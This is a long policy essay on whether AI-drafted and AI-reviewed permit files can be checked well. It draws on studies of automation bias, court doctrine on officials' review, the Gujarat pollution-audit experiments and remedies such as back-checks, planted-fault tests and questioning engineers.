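If the applicant's model and the agency's model both accept a false explanation, only the official who approves the project is left to question it. Nearly every scheme keeps such an official. English ministers promise that a planning officer will approve every assessment, the US Interior Department wants a human in the loop, and the proposed protocol for nuclear licensing requires a named official's signature before anything with legal force is released. How well the signature works as a check depends on what the official can find out before signing.

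### Four minutes a file

A court in Los Angeles shows how little review can lie behind an official's signature, even without AI. When a company that buys unpaid debts sues someone who doesn't respond, it can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without a trial. Court attorneys must first check that the case meets more than a dozen legal requirements, such as that the debt is recent enough to sue over. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, and that the files average about 55 pages. Few defendants answer, so hardly anyone else checks the files for faults.

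Worledge and colleagues had law students recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, which took about 14 minutes a case. In 4 per cent, the students found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt that was too old. In 10 per cent, the company that sued had asked for too much, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment. About half of the cases were chosen only because the company had requested a judgment, and the court had eventually granted all of those requests.

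The researchers then built an assistant that uses language models to assess each requirement and links its answer to the relevant quotation or table in the file. They tested it with 66 law students. Those who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement than those who didn't, and 25.9 per cent faster. It helped most where finding the answer took a long search, cutting errors by up to 62 per cent. The students had more time than court staff do, and most of the requirements have a definite answer somewhere in the file. For questions of that kind, an official with a good tool is probably a better check than one with four minutes and no tool.

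### When the tool is wrong

The results are worse when the tool gives bad advice. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food aid. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw suggested answers from a simulated chatbot. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

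The caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly without a chatbot's suggestions, and 76 per cent with suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate. On the easiest questions, however, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. They also rejected many correct suggestions, and those with the best chatbots would have scored about 20 percentage points higher by accepting every suggestion. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, so an official who could consult the file would probably do better.

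Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent. No agency would knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often, but a good tool also builds trust by being right.

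The effort of correcting an AI's mistake matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. PlanAssist's draft reports create the same temptation, because officers have to rewrite a draft only if they disagree with its recommendation.

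The closest experiment to reading a generated file had doctors review AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They were about as good at noticing missing facts as wrong ones, whereas the machine judges tested in the paper were much worse at noticing missing facts. People may therefore be most useful for catching faults that machine readers overlook. But finding an omission takes time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, argues that nothing in a document points to what is absent, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work.

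Some people do catch a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score for each family. A fault made some of the scores wrong, and in 2020 De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information about each call, so they could judge whether a score made sense.

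*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, whereas studies of experts doing their usual work found a weak effect or no effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which asked people to identify aircraft, the rate of automation bias was 3.9 per cent among participants from the US Military Academy and 9.0 per cent among the general public.

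But expertise adds less as the tools improve. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred experiments that found people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved the result where people were the better judges, but where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse.

### Two faulty files in a hundred

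Suppose a tool's recommendation is right on 98 of every 100 files. An official who handles ten files a day sees a wrong recommendation about once a week. If they catch half of these, their checking finds an error about once every two weeks. If the tool improves to 99.8 per cent, they catch one about every five months. They are unlikely to stay as alert as they were in the first week.

Officials also have less time for each file. If the time savings match the best that PlanAssist's developers report, an official has to find rarer faults in less than half the time.

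Checking can also introduce errors. If the official catches one of the two wrong recommendations but mistakenly overrules one of the 98 right ones, there are still two mistakes. An agency might accept that, or even many new mistakes for each one caught, where a wrong approval could kill people and a wrong refusal only costs money. For loft conversions, the official might do no better than the tool.

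*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a way to calculate how much checking is worthwhile. In its example, looking up one line of a draft takes 3 minutes, checking every line takes 27, and an error that gets through leads to 10 hours of lost time. A full check saves time overall only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are wrong, because 27 minutes is 4.5 per cent of 10 hours. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer would spend 27 minutes to save an average of 12.

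A quick look can still be worthwhile. The paper tested an AI reviewer on faulty drafts, and with a single lookup it caught the error 32 per cent of the time, about twice as often as a random lookup would. If 2 per cent of drafts were wrong, a 3-minute lookup would save almost 4 minutes per draft on average. Two more lookups raised the catch rate only to 48 per cent, which would save less time than the extra 6 minutes they took. People may not search as the AI reviewer did, but these figures suggest it is sensible for an official to glance at the most likely trouble spots and move on.

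Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. If a missed fault did harm equivalent to more than 22.5 hours of work, a full check would be justified even at 2 per cent, and a reactor accident would do vastly more harm than that. But the neighbours would suffer that harm, while the official has to do the checking, with forty more files waiting. An agency therefore can't leave each official to decide how closely to read.

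Airport security managers face a similar problem, because very few bags contain a weapon. They project images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. An agency could do the same by slipping old applications with planted faults into its officials' queues.

### Rules that legitimise the tool

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. The weakest policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Green objects that a person already has some part in most important decisions, and that an agency can satisfy such a rule with a token signature. Other policies stress that officials must be free to depart from the machine's advice, but Green cites evidence that doing so often makes decisions worse,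 as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and so detained more people. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

More seriously, Green argues that these rules make it easier to adopt bad tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of a commercial risk score, but it allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing because a judge would still make the decision. Green argues that the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all. The official who signed also takes the blame if something goes wrong, rather than the managers who bought the tool and set the workload. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" to use the phrase "human in the loop" when nobody has shown that the human makes a difference.

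Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But an official can check a citation or compare a leakage limit with the design documents, and the Los Angeles experiment suggests that people do this well when the tool shows them where to look. Oversight may also fail because agencies design it badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight doesn't arise by accident and that organisations need ways to measure whether it works.

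*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective human oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An English planning officer clearly has the power to refuse. Whether the officer meets the other three conditions depends on how many cases are waiting, whether there is time to visit the site, and whether managers reward speed.

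Green's own remedy is fairly close to this reply. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. In permitting, that would mean testing officials and software together on files with known faults. The reported results for PlanAssist and Elsa include no such test.

### The one who decides must hear

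American law appears to require the attention that Green doubts officials can give. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that limited their fees. The law entitled them to a full hearing, and they said the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but he accepted that subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence as long as the deciding official then considered it.

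During the years-long dispute, a lower court let the traders' lawyers question the Secretary at length about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this should never have happened. Courts don't examine judges on how they reached a decision, and the justices thought officials should have the same protection.

Together, the two decisions require officials to consider the evidence but normally bar questions about whether they did. The Supreme Court later allowed such questions where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour, although skimming a file seldom leaves such evidence. The duty itself may also be weaker for many permits, because the 1936 case concerned a law that required a hearing.

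This arrangement was tolerable while the official relied on staff who had read the file. A Secretary who read only a ten-page memo could ask its author about the rest. If one model wrote the application and another wrote the summary, nobody may have considered the evidence, but the 1941 decision still protects the official.

Software might make the gap easier to see, because a log showing that an official had a 600-page file open for 40 seconds would be better evidence than the traders had in 1936. Courts would then have to decide whether the log only records the agency's conduct or whether using it would be a forbidden inquiry into the official's thinking. An agency worried that courts would allow such logs as evidence might stop keeping them.

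### A hard look at a generated statement

Environmental review is a good test of these rules because Congress required agencies to consider environmental effects but left the decision to them. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must write a detailed statement before it approves a project with significant environmental effects. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, explains that courts require the agency to take a "hard look" at those effects but not to reach a particular outcome. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the law prohibits "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones.

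Two agencies could publish identical statements about a road to a mine. At the first, a biologist might spend a season in the valley and argue with the engineers about the route. At the second, a model might compile the text from existing studies, and the official who signs it might read only the summary. If the statement is accurate and covers what it should, a judge would probably uphold both decisions, because judges review what is on paper. But only the first agency would have taken a hard look in the ordinary sense, and only its review could have changed the route.

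Courts are much better placed to punish a bad draft. They can strike down a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In *Beyond the hype*, a talk to environmental professionals, Schramm (2026) warned that agencies were already receiving machine-written reports with invented citations and text that could describe any site. Schramm added that models can now search a whole administrative record for contradictions. Project opponents will use them for that, which gives agencies a reason to check their drafts. Saren would go further and have courts test the reliability of AI-generated analysis as they test expert evidence.

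The Supreme Court has recently made these challenges harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a railway in Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. It also held that a flaw in the statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval, so opponents have to convince a court that the flaw matters.

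The applicant may have written the statement. In 2023 Congress told agencies to develop procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare it, and the Interior Department, which manages about a fifth of US land, has kept such provisions in its rules. A mining company's model could then draft the document that records the government's hard look. The agency would still be responsible for the document, but its official would be checking the text rather than writing it.

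### Fewer readers at Interior

The order on AI that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed in September 2025 requires a human in the loop, but Richards (2025), in *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*, quotes its promise that AI will "reduce manual review work". Both are possible if the tool takes over searching and the official still does the reading. Yet Beveridge & Diamond note that agencies are cutting staff while the government pushes for faster reviews, which makes it more likely that officials will read less too. In the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, chief AI officer McMaster (2025) promises "meaningful human oversight" of high-impact decisions. The plan also mentions teaching staff that humans in the loop need to "review and accept" AI output, wording that leaves out the possibility of rejecting it.

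The public used to be a second set of readers. Under earlier federal rules, an agency had to publish a draft environmental statement and allow 45 days for comments. A final rule that took effect in February 2026, the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), moved most of the department's procedures into an internal handbook. The department must invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement. According to *Interior claws back NEPA regs* (Northey and Streater, 2026), it no longer has to publish a notice in the government's official journal when it starts a shorter assessment.

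The department argues that NEPA only ever governed its internal process and that the change will make reviews faster. Environmental groups, which are challenging the rules in court, say people will struggle to find out what is happening on public land. For machine-written statements, what matters most is when people can comment. A farmer who comments at the start can mention an old mine shaft, but can't point out that the draft omits it, because the draft doesn't exist yet. Officials can still choose to publish drafts. If they don't, the person who signs may be the only one outside the project team to read the statement before the decision.

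### When a tool counts as high-impact

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a general standard for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a tool before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its users and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool.

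This is much closer to what Green wants than a bare requirement for a human in the loop, although the public doesn't get to approve the tool. Its weak point is the phrase "principal basis". OMB says that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, but also that AI can play a part in an important decision without being a principal basis for it. If a model drafts an environmental statement and an official examines the draft critically, the agency can reasonably say that the model's output isn't the principal basis for the decision, but if the official barely reads it, then it is, and the safeguards apply. The agency would therefore have to admit that its officials don't read what they sign before the rules meant to prevent that would apply.

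Limited pilots are also exempt from the safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and most of the NRC's AI uses were still pilots in March 2026. The officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical work, though the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

The *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead calls for AI agents to look for errors in the output of other AI and for human experts to evaluate each use of AI before it begins. An expert with a week to test a tool can probably learn more about its faults than an official with four minutes per file. But the plan leaves individual errors mostly to machine readers, which tend to miss the same things as machine writers.

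### Misleading reports in English planning

English courts look at the document the decision-makers relied on. When councillors vote on a planning application, they usually work from an officer's report, and a court can cancel the permission if the report seriously misled them about something that mattered. Judges read these reports with some generosity and ignore small slips.

In September 2026 the High Court cancelled permission for 132 flats in Chiswick, west London. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report* explains that a planning inspector had already allowed a smaller, 104-flat scheme on the site. The officer's report criticised that scheme on grounds the inspector had rejected, which made the new one look better. Councillors knew that the inspector had approved the smaller scheme, but the report left out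 the fact that its criticisms contradicted the inspector's findings. The judge found that the councillors had made their decision on a false premise.

The report contradicted the inspector's decision, so a model that compared the two might well have caught the error, though a model could just as easily have made it. PlanAssist drafts officers' reports for smaller applications, and a council that relies on a misleading draft risks losing the permission, whether an officer or a model wrote it. That gives officers a good reason to check what the draft says about earlier decisions.

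The possibility of a court challenge is a limited safeguard, because somebody has to sue, normally within six weeks. A local conservation society brought the Chiswick case, but the neighbour of a couple adding a kitchen is unlikely to pay for a High Court claim and may never see the report. The court would also have had nothing to object to if the report had been accurate but the councillors had not read it.

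## What ties the file to the thing it describes

An official who reads and understands every page of a file has still read only what the applicant wrote. In mathematics, the text would be enough to check the claim. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem holds, even if a machine wrote the proof and nobody has understood it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but they can do that from the text too.

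A permit file contains claims about things outside the text, such as the strength of the soil under a block of flats, the quality of a weld or the health of patients in a trial. Software can confirm that the soil figure is the same on every page and that the foundation calculation follows from it. But if the drillers stopped short of a layer of soft clay, the building may sink even though the calculation is correct.

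In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, showed that the NRC could license a company without checking that it existed. GAO investigators invented a company, applied for a licence to own instruments containing radioactive material, and received it within 28 days. They also applied to the state of Maryland, but withdrew when an official told them that reviewers would visit the company first. Even after regulators had begun checking sites in advance, GAO obtained one licence in a second test with three invented companies, which it reported in 2016.

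### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

The best experiment on how to make reports match reality took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could cause heavy pollution. An auditor from a private firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

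Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports and cut off the water and electricity of a plant that sent no report at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, then roughly $480. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board did not trust the reports and reviewed most of them as a formality.

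To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The table compares these second measurements, called back-checks, with the reported readings for dust from boiler chimneys at plants where the audit system had not changed.

| Dust reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
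| Just below it (75 to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The auditors mostly chose figures just under it, which look less suspicious than very low ones. They also reported such figures for some clean plants, probably because writing one down was cheaper than measuring the true, very low level.

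A model that read any one of these reports would have found a complete form with plausible numbers. By comparing all of them, it might have detected that almost three quarters of the dust readings fell in one narrow band, a pattern real chimneys would be unlikely to produce. The board would then have known that auditors were making up figures, but not which plants were dirty.

### Four changes to the audits

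The experiment ran for two years from 2009 and covered all 473 plants in two regions of Gujarat that the researchers judged eligible for these audits. For a random half of them, the researchers and the board changed the auditors' job in four ways.

They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid every auditor the same fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work. They back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, they also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

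The changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And an auditor who can't afford to take samples will invent them, whoever assigns the audit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that incentives, rather than better auditors, made the difference. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14 per cent there.

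The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one did. The bonus for accuracy may have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began, at the start of the second year. Back-checks may have helped too. When the researchers extended them to plants under the old rules, auditors who had just had one of those plants checked reported more accurately at other plants.

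### What happened to the pollution

Pollution also fell under the new rules, which matters because more honest reports alone would have been a small success. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be chance.

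The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. According to the board's records, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when the plant was above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where they expected the board to punish them, and a truthful report made little difference elsewhere.

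The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, since the plants had records of violations. They put the extra cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300, and called both figures tentative. They also warned that the gains might shrink over time if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

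The board adopted part of the system across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price. The case study doesn't cover whether unannounced back-checks continued, and they may matter most if auditors start to return to their old practices.

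Most permit systems resemble the old Gujarat rules, in that the developer chooses and pays the ecologist who looks for bats and the engineer who models the flood. The 2013 paper quotes a former Indian environment minister on why environmental assessments fail there: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". In the United States, project sponsors may now prepare their own environmental statements too. This conflict of interest existed before language models, but they make a false report easier to write and more convincing.

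### Why doubling the inspections did less

The researchers ran a second experiment on Gujarat plants at the same time. They doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board's inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers' model of the board's decisions suggests that its targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have improved its choices.

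Random back-checks probably worked well because each one tests an auditor who reports on many plants, so catching one false reading puts the auditor's income from all of them at risk. Random inspections did not work well, probably because each one tests a single plant, and most plants are not among the worst.

Suppose a permit file contains 400 factual claims and the agency verifies 20 of them at random. If 40 claims are false, the agency has about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 5 per cent. Random checks are good at exposing a consultant who habitually makes things up, but an agency needs a specialist to decide which claims to verify if it is to catch the one wrong figure that could cause an accident.

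### Does the saved time reach the site?

Agencies often say that AI will free their staff for more important work. If a specialist saves a day on documents and spends it at the plant, machine reading could make the review a stronger check. The published figures from two US agencies don't show whether this is happening.

The FDA was behind on inspections before it had its language model, Elsa, so AI can't have caused the backlog. In September 2024, an Associated Press analysis found that the agency had not returned to about 2,000 drug factories since before the pandemic, or 42 per cent of the registered plants it had inspected before May 2019. FDA guidelines treat five years without an inspection as a significant risk. In November 2024, GAO reported that the FDA had carried out 36 per cent fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019.

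AI could help reduce it. On 6 May 2026 the FDA announced a pilot of one-day inspections, in which AI picks out low-risk sites for a short screening visit. That frees investigators for the risky sites, and the Gujarat results suggest that good targeting makes a big difference. But a model that ranks factories by risk learns from past inspections, so a plant may look safe because nobody has inspected it recently. The FDA could test the ranking by sending full inspection teams to a random sample of the plants it rates low-risk.

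At the conference Turow describes, officials also said that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for reviews. If AI halves that, reviewers gain a quarter of their working week. Most reviewers are not investigators, however. The agency's drug centre and its inspections office are separate enough that they recently had to agree a new plan for coordinating their work, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from the professional society RAPS. The officials gave no figure for additional inspections.

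Reviewers may spend some of the saved time reading rather than inspecting. Before approving a drug, the FDA can inspect the factory that will make it. RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* reports that the new guide stresses using risk to decide whether a visit is necessary and clarifies when staff can use alternatives. One alternative is to request the factory's records, which gives the reviewer another file. In August, FDA (2026) promised a "risk-informed" approach to inspections, which could mean more visits to dangerous plants or fewer visits overall.

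The NRC publishes more detail in its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Inspectors spent 184,433 hours in 2025 on baseline inspections, the routine programme for every reactor. In the first half of 2026 they spent 84,457, about 8 per cent below half the 2025 figure. Hours for all inspection-related work in that half-year were almost exactly half the 2025 total, at 138,895 against 279,469. But the 2025 figures were low, because a government shutdown that began in October left some inspections undone.

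Inspectors also reported fewer faults, issuing 489 findings in 2024, 299 in 2025 and 122 in the first half of 2026. Reactors may have become safer, but inspectors may also have had less time to look, and in April 2026 the agency revised the criteria for recording the least serious faults. On 1 July it introduced a reduced inspection programme, too late to affect these figures. Under it, a smaller team examines how each plant finds and fixes its own problems, and engineering inspections take place every three years and last 175 hours.

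This evidence is not enough to attribute any of these changes to AI. The agency has been shrinking and reorganising, and a presidential order required it to cut burdens on reactor owners. In the nine months to June 2026, 357 people left and 72 joined, and the NRC expected to finish the year about 12 per cent below its budgeted staffing. Meanwhile, the number of open requests to amend reactor licences rose from 192 to 310. If AI is cutting months off reviews, as Basia Sall said, the departures and the growing queue could easily absorb the time it saves. To show that the saved time was going to plant inspections, the NRC would have to publish both the hours its reviewers saved and the hours it moved to inspection.

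### Matching the remedy to the fault

Suppose a company applies to build a chemical storage tank beside a river, and the project has four faults. The table shows which of four possible remedies would probably find each fault.

| | Two pages give different wall thicknesses | The soil is weaker than every page says | Nobody at the company understands the relief valve | Operators overfill the tank after approval |
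|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second soil test | No | Yes | No | No |
| An independent model that reads the file | Usually | No | No | No |
| Questioning the engineers in person | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually | No |
| A sensor that reports the tank's level | No | No | No | Yes |

An agency that bought only the model, probably the cheapest of the four, would find one fault. Three other remedies work indirectly. Planted errors show how often reviewers miss faults, personal liability gives the company a reason to look for its own, and dropping useless documents frees the money for everything else.

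### Going back to measure

Back-checks have the strongest evidence behind them, and they need not take much staff time. English councils receive 245,000 householder applications a year and could visit 2 per cent of the sites to compare the drawings with the house and its neighbours. If each visit took three hours including travel, the total would be about 14,700 hours a year, or nine full-time officers for the whole country. PlanAssist would save around 200,000 hours a year if it matched its best pilot result on every application, so the visits would use about 7 per cent of that saving.

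At that rate, a drawing agent who submitted 50 applications a year and left the neighbour's window off every one would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught within the year. A family that applies once in twenty years would run almost no risk. Back-checks therefore suit professionals who work on many files, such as surveyors, soil laboratories and ecologists. For reactors and chemical plants, specialists should also choose some of the claims to verify.

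Managers can easily weaken back-checks without abolishing them. They can cut the sample when budgets are tight, warn people before a visit, or pick the nearest sites. Gujarat's software for assigning auditors is a good model because officials don't make the choice.

### Testing the reviewers

An agency can test its review process by planting errors in old applications. Suppose specialists plant one serious fault in each of 60 applications, and reviewers catch 45 of them. Their detection rate is 75 per cent, give or take about 11 points. Running the review software alone on the same files would show whether the human reviewers add anything. If specialists spent two hours on each fault and reviewers three hours on each file, one round would take 300 hours.

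Airport screening shows how such tests can go wrong. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The fake weapons that managers project onto X-ray screens test only whether a screener recognises a shape, whereas the investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including the search that should follow an alarm.

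Agencies would face the same gap between a planted fault and a real one. Reviewers might learn what planted faults look like, and a software company could tune its product to find them. Managers with a target to meet might also choose easy ones. Faults taken from real accidents and withdrawn approvals would be harder to game, and some should be omissions, which are the hardest for machine readers to detect. GAO's invented company tested the whole process, because a reviewer could have passed only by finding out whether the company existed.

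### Asking the engineers

Questioning a company's engineers in person is the most direct response to Guerra and Khlaaf's worry that a company might submit a good file without understanding its own plant. On the day of the interview, the agency would choose ten claims from the hazard analysis and ask the engineers responsible where each figure came from, what could make it wrong and what they would do if it were. The engineers could bring drawings and calculations but no language model.

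This would add little work to the review of a large project. Four officials could do it in a day, while the NuScale review took more than a quarter of a million hours. The NRC already requires reactor operators to pass written and practical examinations before they can run a plant. It has no similar examination for the people who write the safety case, although the advisory committee's questions to NuScale about boron came close to one.

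Engineers use software at work, so their answers without it may be a poor guide to how they would run the plant. That objection is reasonable for a question about a formula but less convincing for one about what happens when two pumps fail, because operators may have only minutes to act. A nervous engineer or one working in a second language could also do badly despite knowing the plant well, so the agency should treat a poor answer as a reason to look further rather than as grounds for refusal.

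Companies would prepare for the questioning, and some of that coaching would help, because an engineer who studies the pumps for a week to answer questions about them learns something useful. The questioning would lose its value if companies sent a professional presenter or if the agency asked the same ten questions every time. Questioning also depends on officials who know enough to notice a bad answer, and fewer officials will if they have stopped reading files themselves. There seems to be no experiment on oral questioning in permitting comparable to the one in Gujarat.

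### Live data and the power to act on it

Sensors can monitor a plant every minute, long after the review ends. They are useful for anything measurable, such as emissions or water temperature, but an agency can't use them to decide whether to approve something that hasn't been built.

Gujarat has tried this too. 3ie (2020), which funds evaluations of development programmes, describes a trial in which plants installed devices that measure their emissions continuously, but only some sent the data to the board. The difference between the groups was weak. The researchers suggested this was because having the device may have changed behaviour at all the plants, and because the board could not yet punish anyone based on its readings.

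A later trial in the city of Surat points towards the second reason. J-PAL reports that 344 factories were already using the monitors when researchers put a random half into an emissions market. In such a market, the regulator caps total pollution and factories must hold permits for what they emit, which they can buy from cleaner factories. The factories in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with the others. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* adds that 99 per cent of participating plants complied and that pollution control costs fell by more than 10 per cent. Since both groups had monitors, the improvement came from putting a price on the readings.

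A plant could move a sensor's probe, let its calibration drift or switch it off on a night when emissions are high, so somebody has to check the sensors too. An accurate test can also mislead. Volkswagen's diesel cars met US limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the limit.

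### Making somebody answer for a claim

A company's directors might read a generated file more carefully if they could go to prison for what it contains. US law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency. That law is hard to apply when a model writes the file, because a director who never read the false statement did not know about it.

In 2002, Congress tried to close this kind of gap for company accounts by requiring chief executives to certify them personally. The first chief executive to stand trial under that law was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him too.

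Food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. Prosecutors did not have to prove he intended harm, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. A similar rule for licence applications would stop directors from blaming the software. It would also frighten some honest people away from signing, and the fine in Park's case was only $250.

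Even when someone is liable for a false report, regulators need a way to detect it. The plants in Gujarat faced closure for years while their auditors invented readings, and the threat began to work when the board could check them. Without back-checks, a personal certificate could become another form to sign, with a lawyer adding "to the best of my knowledge" to each sentence. A declaration of AI use has the same weakness, because it discloses how someone wrote the text but provides no evidence about the soil.

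### A different reader or a different source

Agencies can also use a different model to read the file than the applicant used to write it. This costs very little per file, but the best models tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is modest.

Giving the reader another source of information would probably help more than changing the model. A model with the inspector's photographs, the drillers' logs or last year's sensor data could compare the file with something the drafting model did not write. Boeing's flight-test records would have served this purpose. Someone still has to judge how good each source is. Steven Musser, an FDA official, told the conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without weighing the quality of the studies.

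### Dropping documents that never mattered

The cheapest remedy is to stop requiring the kinds of documents that have never changed a decision. The applicant's model would not need to write them, the agency's would not need to read them, and the saved hours could go to site visits. Agencies could search old files for such documents, much as the NRC could search for questions that never led to a change in a plant.

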